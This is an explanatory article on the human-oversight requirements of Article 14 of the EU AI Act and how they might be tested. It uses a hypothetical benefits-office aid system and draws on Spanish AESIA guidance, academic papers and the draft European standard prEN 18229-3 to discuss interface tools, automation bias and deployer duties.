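# Human-machine interface tools for overseeing high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: what the law asks for and how to test it

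## Who oversees a high-risk AI system, and what must they be able to do?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses. A high-risk system must meet these requirements before a company may sell it or an organisation may use it. One of the requirements, set out in Article 14, is human oversight. People must be able to follow what the system is doing while it is in use, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong.

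In a hypothetical case, a family applies to its local benefits office for family aid. Software from an outside company reads the application, looks up the parents' income in the tax register and proposes an amount, say €310 a month. An official sees the proposal on a screen beside the family's file and decides what the family receives, either by confirming the proposed amount or by entering a different one.

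### The company, the office and the official

The company is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or for free. The benefits office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. An office that commissioned the software and put it into service under its own name would be both deployer and provider, with the duties of each.

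The official is the overseer. The Act has no single word for this person. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, uses the phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". Article 14 and Article 26, which sets out the deployer's obligations, place duties on the company that designed the screen and on the office that assigned the official to use it, but not on the official personally.

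### What makes a system high-risk

A system can become high-risk through its use or through the product it sits in.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The European Commission explains in *High-risk use cases in certain sensitive areas* that these areas could pose significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement, migration and decisions about public benefits. The Commission's *Essential Services* page gives an example very close to the family-aid case: a system works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission classes this system as high-risk.

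A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The same page classifies a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler then investigates. The flag alone can delay or suspend a payment. However, software that only suggests which official should handle an application is outside the category, and a tool that translates applications from a foreign language falls under an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. These examples are guidance and, unlike the Act, are not legally binding. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines about the classification until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

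The product route depends on Annex I, which lists EU product laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and other goods. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. A function that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

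The Omnibus also changed how Article 14 applies to some products. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products in the other part of the annex, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit specific AI Act requirements, including Article 14, where the product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Article 14's requirements for medical devices are therefore less settled than its requirements for the aid software.

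### When the duties begin

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its recitals, lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Both new dates are fixed and do not depend on when standards are published, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

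The high-risk rules do not apply to a given model of a system if its provider lawfully placed the first unit on the market before the relevant date, unless someone later changes its design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that bought the aid software in 2026 and left the design alone could therefore use it until then without meeting Article 14. A private bank with a credit-scoring system from the same year has no final deadline as long as the design stays unchanged.

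### What Article 14 requires

The first paragraph of Article 14 states the general duty: providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The next three paragraphs fill in the purpose, the means and the abilities that overseers need. (A fifth adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification.)

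Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. In the aid case, the obvious risk is that a family goes without money it has a right to. The aim covers both the intended use of the system and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a departure from the intended use that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. For example, a provider could foresee that an office with a backlog might confirm proposals by the hundred, even if the instructions tell officials to check every one.

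Article 14(3) describes two kinds of oversight measure, and a provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where technically feasible. The aid software could, for instance, hold back every payment until the official has opened the income record. The deployer carries out the second kind, for example by following an instruction to have a second official review each refusal. Whichever kind it uses, the provider must identify the measures before the system reaches the market. The measures must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a tool that proposes small one-off grants may need less oversight than one that can cut off a family's main income.

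Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". There are five abilities:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The official knows that the software handles irregular self-employed income badly, and can see that proposals for one district all fell by a fifth in the same week.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. After two hundred sound proposals the official feels inclined to confirm the next one unread, and knows that this inclination is a hazard of the job.
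- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The screen shows "€310, 92%", and the official knows whether the percentage is the chance that the amount is right or only a measure of how complete the application was.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The mother brings a letter proving that her eldest child has moved back home, and the official replaces €310 with €420.
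- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. After an update the software starts leaving newborn children out of its calculations. The official halts it, and families who already receive aid go on receiving their last correct amount.

The example under (e) shows why the law mentions a safe state. If stopping the software also stopped every payment, the stop itself would do harm. An override under (d) affects one family's amount, while an intervention or stop under (e) affects how the system runs, and so potentially every family in the queue.

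Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply a system that enables overseers to do these things, but a busy or careless official may still not do them. Point (b) requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and a person can know that they tend to over-trust a machine and still do it. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as the aid software does. Relying on the software is a problem only when it leads an official to accept a wrong proposal. Most proposals may be right, and an official who changed correct amounts out of general suspicion would harm families too.

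### In the loop and on the loop

Writing on human oversight often uses two phrases that do not appear in Article 14. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete a decision until a person acts. The aid case so far works this way, since no money moves before the official confirms. A human is "on the loop" when the system decides and acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The benefits office would have a human on the loop if the software paid each family automatically and an official watched the day's payments on a dashboard and could halt them.

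Writers use these terms somewhat differently, and one office can use both arrangements, paying routine renewals automatically and sending every refusal to an official. Article 14 does not require either arrangement in every case. The choice changes which abilities matter most. An official who confirms each amount mainly needs to interpret the proposal, resist the temptation to accept it unread, and override it when it is wrong. An official at the dashboard does not study most cases, so being able to spot anomalies and stop the system in time matters far more.

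### What the deployer must add

A well-designed screen achieves little if the person using it doesn't know what to look for or has no power to act on it. Article 26(2), as the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. If the benefits office trains its officials thoroughly but lets only a department head change an amount, the officials lack the necessary authority, regardless of what controls the software gives them.

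The office must use the system according to the provider's instructions, but it can organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. It must also monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when officials follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell the families that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide their cases.

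Either the provider or the deployer can fail even when the other does its part. For example, a provider can deliver software that makes overriding easy, but the office using it can punish officials for falling behind. An office can also appoint skilled people with full authority but buy a system that gives them no information for judging its outputs.

### Who checks

Before the aid software reaches the market, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Omnibus's recitals indicate that, among Annex III systems, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, so the aid company assesses its own product. For Annex I products, the check becomes part of the assessment that the product law already requires.

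A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, can make that assessment easier. Once its reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

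After the sale, the market surveillance authority takes over responsibility for checking. This national body inspects AI systems already on the market and can order a provider to correct or withdraw them. These authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the high-risk duties start to apply to new aid software. The Commission's AI Office takes the national authority's place for some systems built on general-purpose AI models, where the same corporate group makes both the model and the system. In the family-aid case, a market surveillance authority may well be the first outside body to examine whether the official could have caught a wrong amount, and it would do so after the software had started deciding what families receive.

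## What does "appropriate human-machine interface tools" mean in the AI Act?

An authority that inspects the family-aid software will have to judge whether the official's screen is good enough, but the Act does not define "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The European Commission's copy of Article 3 lists 68 definitions, and none covers "human-machine interface", "tools" or "human oversight". When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they defined small and mid-sized companies but not this phrase. Its meaning has to come from the sentence around it, from neighbouring provisions and, in the end, from the courts.

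### The words of Article 14(1)

The sentence introduces the tools with the words "including with", so they are only part of the duty to make effective oversight possible. A provider could supply an excellent screen and still fail in that duty, for example if the software pays the family before the official can open the file.

The tools also appear to be compulsory. Article 14(3)(a) includes the qualifier "when technically feasible" and parts of Article 13 include "where applicable", but Article 14(1) applies neither to the tools. The best counter-argument is that the words "either one or both" in Article 14(3) may allow a provider to leave every oversight measure to the deployer. If so, it is hard to see why the provider must always build an interface, and the text does not resolve this.

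The qualifiers "commensurate" in Article 14(3) and "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) give some guidance on what the tools must suit to be "appropriate". An authority can use "commensurate" to demand more from a dangerous system, while a provider can use "proportionate" to resist a measure whose burden outweighs the protection it gives. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, conclude that someone must assess the measures case by case, and that not every system needs every measure in full. They contrast a factory robot, which might need a stop button, with a tool that recommends university applicants, where it may be enough that staff can overrule a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

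The tools must presumably also suit the overseer. A benefits official may know family law thoroughly but know no statistics, so a screen that suits a data analyst could be useless to her.

"Tools" is a loose word. It also appears in Article 14(4)(c), in the phrase "interpretation tools and methods", so a tool can be something that helps a person understand an output as well as a button or a field.

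The standard for "effectively" is the aim set out in Article 14(2), which is to reduce risks. Sterz and colleagues read the word as a minimum threshold, meaning that the measures must be capable of achieving that aim.

### What changed after the 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022), a paper for researchers in human-computer interaction, quotes the proposal's Article 14 at length. The phrase "appropriate human-machine interface tools" is the same in the proposal and in the law that entered into force in 2024, but lawmakers rewrote the list of abilities that the tools must support.

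| Ability | 2021 proposal | Act as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understanding | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| (a) Monitoring | detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible" | detect and address anomalies, with no mention of speed |
| (c) Interpreting | consider "in particular the characteristics of the system" and the interpretation tools | consider, "for example", the interpretation tools |
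| (e) Stopping | a "stop" button or similar procedure | the same, but it must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" |

The overseer now needs to understand less, but a provider can no longer satisfy point (e) with a stop button that only cuts the power.

The lawmakers also gave deployers a binding duty, in Article 26, to assign oversight to competent people. The proposal had mentioned overseers' competence only in a non-binding recital, as Sterz and colleagues point out. Some negotiators wanted to move more of the oversight to deployers. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the final Article 14 does not reflect this, so designing the interface remains the provider's job.

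### The provisions around the phrase

The Act's recitals explain its purposes but are not legally binding. *Recital 73* comes closest to describing what an interface is for. Under it, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its human operator. The system should also have mechanisms that guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene.

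Article 13 governs what the provider must tell the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents of the instructions for use, and four entries bear on interfaces:

- Point 3(b)(iv): where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
- Point 3(b)(vii): where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
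- Point 3(d): the oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.
- Point 3(f): where relevant, the mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting the system's logs.

Point 3(b)(iv) requires a provider to describe the system's explanation function if it has one, but not to build one. Article 13 is also about informing an organisation, whereas Article 14 is about enabling particular people to oversee the system. A clear manual on the benefits office's server may satisfy Article 13 without helping an official who has forty files to finish in a morning.

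Annex IV sets out the technical documentation that the provider must compile. Point 1(g) requires "a basic description of the user-interface provided to the deployer", and point 1(h) repeats this, adding "where applicable". Point 2(e) also requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. A few screenshots could meet point 1 but not point 2(e), because they do not show why the measures are sufficient.

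### Screens and buttons, or every channel

Engineers usually use "human-machine interface" to mean the panel or screen through which an operator sees a machine's state and controls it. On this narrow reading, the aid company must give the official a display of the proposed amount, a field for changing it and a way to halt the software. This reading fits ordinary usage. It also gives the phrase in Article 14 its own effect, because if a manual counted as an interface tool, the phrase would add nothing to Article 13's duty to supply instructions.

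A broader reading includes every means by which an overseer learns about the system or acts on it, such as an alert sent to the official's phone, a weekly chart of overridden cases, or software that picks out cases for closer review. Sterz and colleagues describe software of this last kind for recruitment. It would set aside the applicants whom the AI had clearly assessed fairly, so that a person would have fewer cases to examine.

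The broad reading fits Article 14(4) better. Under point (a), overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, and an official whose screen shows one family at a time will probably never notice that proposals for a whole district have dropped by a fifth. A weaker argument is that Annex IV uses "user-interface" where Article 14 uses "human-machine interface tools", so the drafters might have meant something wider by the latter. But they also left two nearly identical entries side by side in that annex, so their choice of words is weak evidence.

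Even on the broad reading, a tool has to reach the overseer while the system is running, because people must be able to oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". This excludes a slide shown only at an earlier training day.

The choice mainly affects who must build what, since anything that falls outside "tools" can still be necessary for effective oversight. Regulators may treat the interface as a separate item anyway. For example, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, gives it its own heading in guidance on human oversight.

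### A list of features or a result

A provider would probably prefer a duty to supply features. It could then comply by building a feature for each of the five abilities in Article 14(4). The text gives this reading some support, since it requires only that overseers "are enabled" to do these things. The provider also does not hire the overseers or set their workload.

But paragraph 4 opens "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", which ties the list to effective oversight. The list also makes a poor checklist. Sterz and colleagues note that it mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limitations, and that it never mentions the system's input. In the aid case, the error may lie entirely in the input. If the software used last year's income record, the official can catch the mistake only by seeing that record, and a provider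 that worked through points (a) to (e) mechanically might not think to show it.

Two other provisions support reading Article 14 as requiring a result. Annex IV, point 2(g), requires the provider to document the metrics and test reports it used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14. Following harmonised standards creates only a presumption of conformity, and Sterz and colleagues expect that in a dispute the courts will still have to examine whether the particular measures were effective.

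A workable version of the result in question is that the kind of people the office will foreseeably assign, working in foreseeable conditions, can catch and correct enough errors. It can't be that no official ever confirms a wrong amount, but the Act puts no number on "enough". Even so, a provider that has never watched an official use its screen would struggle to show that it had met such a duty.

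### What "remain aware" can require

Automation bias is hard to fit with the idea of a duty of result, because awareness of it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act. An earlier European Parliament opinion cited experiments on the problem and called for safety by design, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

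Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will choose the easiest option, a notice on the login page saying that users may over-rely on the system, and they argue that this would not be enough. Article 14(1) makes effectiveness the legal standard, which would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether a warning worked. Awareness is meant to reduce biased decisions, so evidence that overseers defer to the system could count as evidence that the measure failed.

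They then divide responsibility for automation bias according to who controls its causes. Psychologists trace the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability, interface design and other factors. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for those two factors, even though the article never mentions automation bias. As examples of possible measures, they cite efforts against racial and gender bias in American courts, which include reminders in the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records of past decisions.

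Their position is less settled than it sounds, because elsewhere in the paper they complain that the Act limits measures against automation bias to raising awareness, and they leave open whether the legislator thought awareness sufficient. A screen that makes the official wait ten seconds before confirming might reduce over-reliance without making her more aware of it. Point (b), read literally, does not require this delay. Article 14(1) might require it if oversight would be ineffective without it, and so seems a firmer basis for their conclusion than the word "aware" in point (b).

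Laux and Ruschemeier also raise two problems for their own reading. To be safe, providers could design interfaces that push people to reject outputs, and families would then lose correct amounts to needless overrides. Bias is also hard to prove because a single decision rarely shows it, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine records such as the time stamps of decisions.

People will sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a provider of recruitment software treats a selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not require anyone to use the provider's threshold. An overseer who ignores the software's warning in such a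 case has not necessarily made a mistake.

As a partial remedy, they propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias could be the gold standard, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

### Explanation and action

Much technical work on oversight has focused on explaining how a model reached its output. Urquhart and colleagues think this is partly because many technologists misread the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as granting a right to an explanation. They warn against repeating the mistake with the AI Act. They write that "Action not explanation is imperative" and read the transparency required by Article 13 as serving the oversight required by Article 14, so that overseers can prevent harm.

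They cite research that found that organisations using explanation methods mostly give them to engineers for debugging. They also argue that designers should study the work in which people use a system, because an overseer acts within an organisation and not just on a machine. For the benefits office, this might mean finding out how officials obtain a missing document before deciding what the screen should show.

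The text supports them only in part. Three of the five abilities in Article 14(4), points (a) to (c), concern what overseers know, and only (d) and (e) concern what they do. An official who has a working override button but can't tell which amounts are wrong would have to guess when to use it. Sterz and colleagues treat the power to change something and sufficient knowledge of the situation as separate conditions, both necessary. Still, Urquhart and colleagues supply a useful way to choose between explanations, which is to ask whether the official can act on them. "This proposal uses the 2024 tax record" gives her something to check, while a list of the twelve factors that most influenced the amount may be accurate but leave her with nothing to do.

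The EU Machinery Regulation combines the two concerns differently. It covers the human-machine interface under ergonomics, alongside fatigue and stress, and requires manufacturers to adapt the interface to the foreseeable characteristics of operators. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour evolves by itself must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a form they can understand. These requirements are more specific than Article 14 about who the interface must suit and when information must arrive, since a worker beside a robot arm needs to know about a movement before it happens. But the Regulation starts from the operator's working conditions, while Article 14 starts from the risks that oversight must reduce, including risks to people who never see the interface. The Commission will have to combine the two approaches when it writes oversight requirements for AI into the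 machinery rules.

### Whether approval counts as oversight

The official in the aid case confirms every amount, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would not call her an overseer for that alone. They classify human roles by their causal effect. A person in the loop is constitutive, because the process needs their action to continue, while a person on the loop is corrective, because they can step in to change or stop it. They argue that oversight is a corrective role, and that the person must also be prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it is part of the process but does not oversee it.

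Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's own terms, and the Act does not fit their scheme neatly. Article 14(4)(b) singles out systems that give recommendations for human decisions, where the person who decides is often also the one who oversees. Article 14(5) goes further by including a gate in the article on human oversight. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

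Their scheme allows for this, because one person may hold both roles. They warn, however, that an official who takes part in the process can lose the distance she needs to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at overall patterns, or designing the system to show where the official's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

The modest version of the claim, that mandatory approval is not enough to make oversight effective, fits the Act well. A "confirm" button is therefore part of the payment process, and the oversight tools are whatever in the interface helps the official find a reason not to press it and lets her act on it.

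Complying with Article 14 also does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the later human decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that producing a score can count as an automated decision even where the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties.

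### Four hard cases

Suppose the aid company sells only an API (application programming interface), with no screen. The office's own software sends a family's data through the API and receives an amount. Annex IV, point 1(d), lists APIs among the forms in which a provider may market a system. On the narrow reading, an API is not a human-machine interface, because it connects two machines. But it would be odd if a provider could escape the duty by leaving out the screen. Article 14(3)(b) supports a more sensible reading, in which the provider identifies the measures and the office implements them. The API then has to carry what the office's screen will need, such as the income record used, warnings about types of case that the system handles badly, and a command to halt the system. An API that returns only "310" would fail on any of these readings if the official needs that other information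 to catch errors.

A raw log file of thousands of lines of time stamps and codes is a channel of information in the broad sense. Whether it is an appropriate tool depends on who reads it and when. A benefits official with no viewer and no key to the codes cannot use it. An engineer who reviews it every Friday may spot the district where amounts have dropped. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight. It corrects the system's future behaviour but comes too late for families the office has already underpaid. If the office holds all payments until the review is finished, the same log can help prevent that harm.

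The readings can lead to very different requirements for the bare confidence score, "€310, 92%". If the provider owes only features, it could define the percentage on page 60 of its instructions and cite Article 13(3)(b)(vii). If it owes a result, officials must understand the number correctly while working. If the duty is mainly about action, even correct understanding may not be enough, because an official cannot tell from 92% which record to check. The score becomes more useful with a rule attached, for instance that a second official reviews every proposal below 80%.

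In the last case, the office builds its own dashboard on top of the company's software. Under Article 25, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

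An office that builds its own dashboard should remain a deployer if the company planned for this and the office follows the company's specification of what the dashboard must show. But if the office replaces the company's screen with one that hides the income record and drops the override field, it has made a change that the company did not plan for and that affects compliance with Article 14. The office could argue that a separate dashboard is not part of the "AI system" and so cannot modify it, and the definitions do not clearly rule this out. If that argument fails, the office takes on all the provider's obligations for the system, including the duty to design it for effective oversight.

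## What have regulators and standards bodies said the interface should contain?

The Act does not define "appropriate", so a provider will look elsewhere for a more concrete description of the interface. The two documents that come closest are guidance from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, and a draft European standard on human oversight, neither of which is binding. The Spanish guidance is free to read but contains very little about the interface. The draft standard seems more detailed, but the standards bodies sell the text and can still change it.

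### What the Spanish agency asks for

AESIA developed its guide during Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies and authorities work through the Act's requirements together. It revised the guide on 10 December 2025 and planned to revise it again once the Digital Omnibus became law.

AESIA's section on the human-machine interface consists of one paragraph and a few short notes. AESIA says that the provider supplies the interface, the deployer uses it while the system is running, and both technical and non-technical people must be able to supervise the system through it. It also says the Act mentions the interface because monitoring screens are common in traditional software but usually still at an early stage for AI systems. For an example, it refers readers to its previous section, on adapting language to different users. The interface section doesn't list what a screen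 must show, set a deadline for information to arrive, or explain how a provider could check that people understand the screen.

The documents that AESIA suggests a provider prepare include eight user manuals for the interface, each explaining how the deployer can monitor one of the Act's other requirements: risk management, data, technical documentation, records, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This implies an interface that covers all eight subjects, which is a lot to ask. A benefits official has little use for a cybersecurity display, although the office's technicians may need one. The guide doesn't sort the subjects by user, so a provider could write all the manuals and still give the official a poor screen.

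AESIA recommends three techniques from its companion guide on transparency to help people interpret outputs. The system should present information from the general to the particular, adapt its language to the reader, and use counterfactuals, which state what would have to be different for the output to change. In the family-aid case, a counterfactual might read "€420 if the eldest child lived at home". That would help the official more than a general account of the model, because she could ask the mother where the child lives.

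### The aid system and the insulin pump

AESIA illustrates its advice with two invented systems and warns against treating them as specifications. One proposes aid for families, much like the software in the family-aid case, and the other is an insulin pump.

The people who grant aid should receive four kinds of information in natural language:

- whether they are complying with the policies for granting aid
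- how accurate the predictions of social exclusion turn out to be
- how consistent the predictions are for families with similar characteristics
- details of all the system's predictions and decisions.

The third item could be very useful. If the software proposes €310 for one family and about €400 each for forty similar ones, the official has a reason to look again. The second is harder to provide. Aid is supposed to prevent social exclusion, so when a family receives aid and stays out of poverty, a correct prediction may look wrong because the aid worked. The guide doesn't mention this problem, but an accuracy figure on the screen could mislead the official unless the provider deals with it.

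Technicians should get the same information from a technical perspective. The system should also be able to show families why they received a particular amount or were rejected, and under what conditions they would qualify.

In the insulin example, doctors need enough medical detail to judge whether the doses are having the right effect. Patients should get the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up. The system proposes each dose, and the doctor validates or adjusts it using the patient's blood values before the patient fills the pump. Staff also monitor the incoming readings and handle alerts from the system or the patient. AESIA wants training to pay special attention to new versions, such as an update that changes the timing of doses.

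A scenario near the start of the guide shows a problem with this design. A device fault corrupts the blood readings, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor reviews it, and the patient injects it. AESIA presents this as a case for medical supervision, but a doctor who sees only the corrupted readings may find the dose reasonable. To catch the error, she would need something independent of the faulty device, such as a warning about the sensor or a second measurement, and the worked example includes neither.

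### The forced-error mode

AESIA's most specific proposal is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer then analyses how people respond, to see whether they rely on the system too much and how well they can supervise it.

In the insulin example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor passes by noticing the problem, marking the proposal as wrong and entering the correct dose. In the aid example, the proposed range doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official must flag it and enter the right one. Both examples test correction as well as detection, so an official who senses that €310 is wrong but can't work out the right amount would not pass.

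The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and again for training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate error in the live system could become a real one. The test environment should contain the same kinds of data and cases as the live system. Keeping deliberate errors out of the live system protects families and patients, but officials who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do in routine work with a backlog.

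If only the deployer runs the test, the results arrive after the provider has completed its conformity assessment and sold the product. AESIA asks the provider for manuals describing the mode but not for results from using it. A provider that wanted evidence for its own assessment would have to recruit officials and run the test itself.

The agency is also unclear about how strongly it recommends the mode. It tells readers to include one where it discusses automation bias, but says only that the system "may" have one where it describes the mode. Its examples also contain only wrong proposals. An official who rejected everything would spot every forced error, so a useful test also needs correct proposals.

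### A preference for approval in advance

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, and uses that arrangement in both examples. It describes a human on the loop as a person who can reverse the system's actions afterwards. It is less keen on this arrangement because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. For example, a family that misses its rent can lose its home before anyone corrects the payment.

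The guide acknowledges that individual review is often impossible when a system handles many actions, yet it recommends the arrangement for high-risk uses even when the volume is high. This looks like the weakest part of the advice, because a high volume gives officials a reason to confirm proposals without reading them and, as Baum and Laux argue, approval alone is not oversight. Time creates a similar problem in the insulin example. If the pump needed a new dose every few minutes, a doctor couldn't review each one, and waiting for her could harm the patient.

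The deployer chooses between the two arrangements, and the provider has to build the mechanisms that each one needs. Both arrangements need two features. The first is a way to deactivate the system immediately, alongside a business continuity plan so that the office can restore the service. The second is a record, for every case, of what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. The aid software would store both the €310 proposal and the €420 that the official entered, so the office could later count how often its staff change an amount.

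### The draft European standard

The draft standard is prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft that the European standards organisations have not yet adopted. According to the project page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, the draft contains requirements as well as guidance, applies to all sectors, and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires.

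The main clause begins with risk management. Its headings include risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict". AESIA's guide covers none of these subjects separately. The reaction timeframe matters a great deal to an interface because an official approving next month's aid can wait a day for a missing document, while a doctor with a patient on a pump may have less than an hour to act.

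The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review
- alert-triggered intervention
- continuous monitoring.

In ordinary usage, an official who checks last week's payments is doing a retrospective review. If the software warns her that amounts in one district have dropped and she halts the payments, that is an alert-triggered intervention. A colleague who watches a dashboard all day is doing continuous monitoring. The review needs a searchable history, the intervention needs a warning that reaches the right person, and the monitoring needs a live display. The draft may define these terms differently.

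A separate part on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer covers the conditions for doing so, limits on residual risk (the risk that remains after other protective measures) and specifications for notifications. Other headings cover awareness of automation bias, testing for it, support for interpreting outputs, and training material. The draft also treats "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition" as separate intervention functions, whereas Article 14(4)(d) lists the first three together.

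The two headings on automation bias and the next part, on interpretation, all start on page 21, so the text on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page. That is probably too short for a full test procedure, with participants, cases and pass marks, unless the draft refers to another document for those details.

The word "interface" appears in only one heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. That part also covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications, and the independence and competence of reviewers. These subjects follow from the two-person check in Article 14(5). Other clauses may well contain interface requirements under different headings.

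More of the text is public for Part 1 of the same series, a related draft on logging. The sample in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires logs that let deployers monitor the system's operation. It also counts an expected change that fails to occur as a loggable event. In the aid case, that could be a family's amount not rising after a child is born, an error that a list of completed actions would miss. But the draft defines traceability by whether a competent authority or the provider can reconstruct how the system functioned, and doesn't mention the overseer, so a log could meet the definition even if a benefits official couldn't understand it.

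The numbering of the series has caused some confusion. The Spanish agency AESIA refers readers to Part 1 for logging, transparency and human oversight together. In February 2026 the German technology association VDE still expected Part 1 to turn the oversight duties into engineering measures (*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems*, 2026). By March the Serbian standards institute had listed a Part 3 titled "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The current Part 3 has only human oversight in its title, and a provider that follows AESIA's reference to Part 1 today will find the logging draft instead of the oversight one.

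### When a provider could rely on the standard

In summer 2026 the draft went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments. The British edition came out on 30 July, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October. There seems to be no public result as of early December 2026.

The European standards for the AI Act are behind schedule. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN now lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging part, which entered its enquiry in May 2026. If the oversight part takes as long, it will appear around August 2027, about four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

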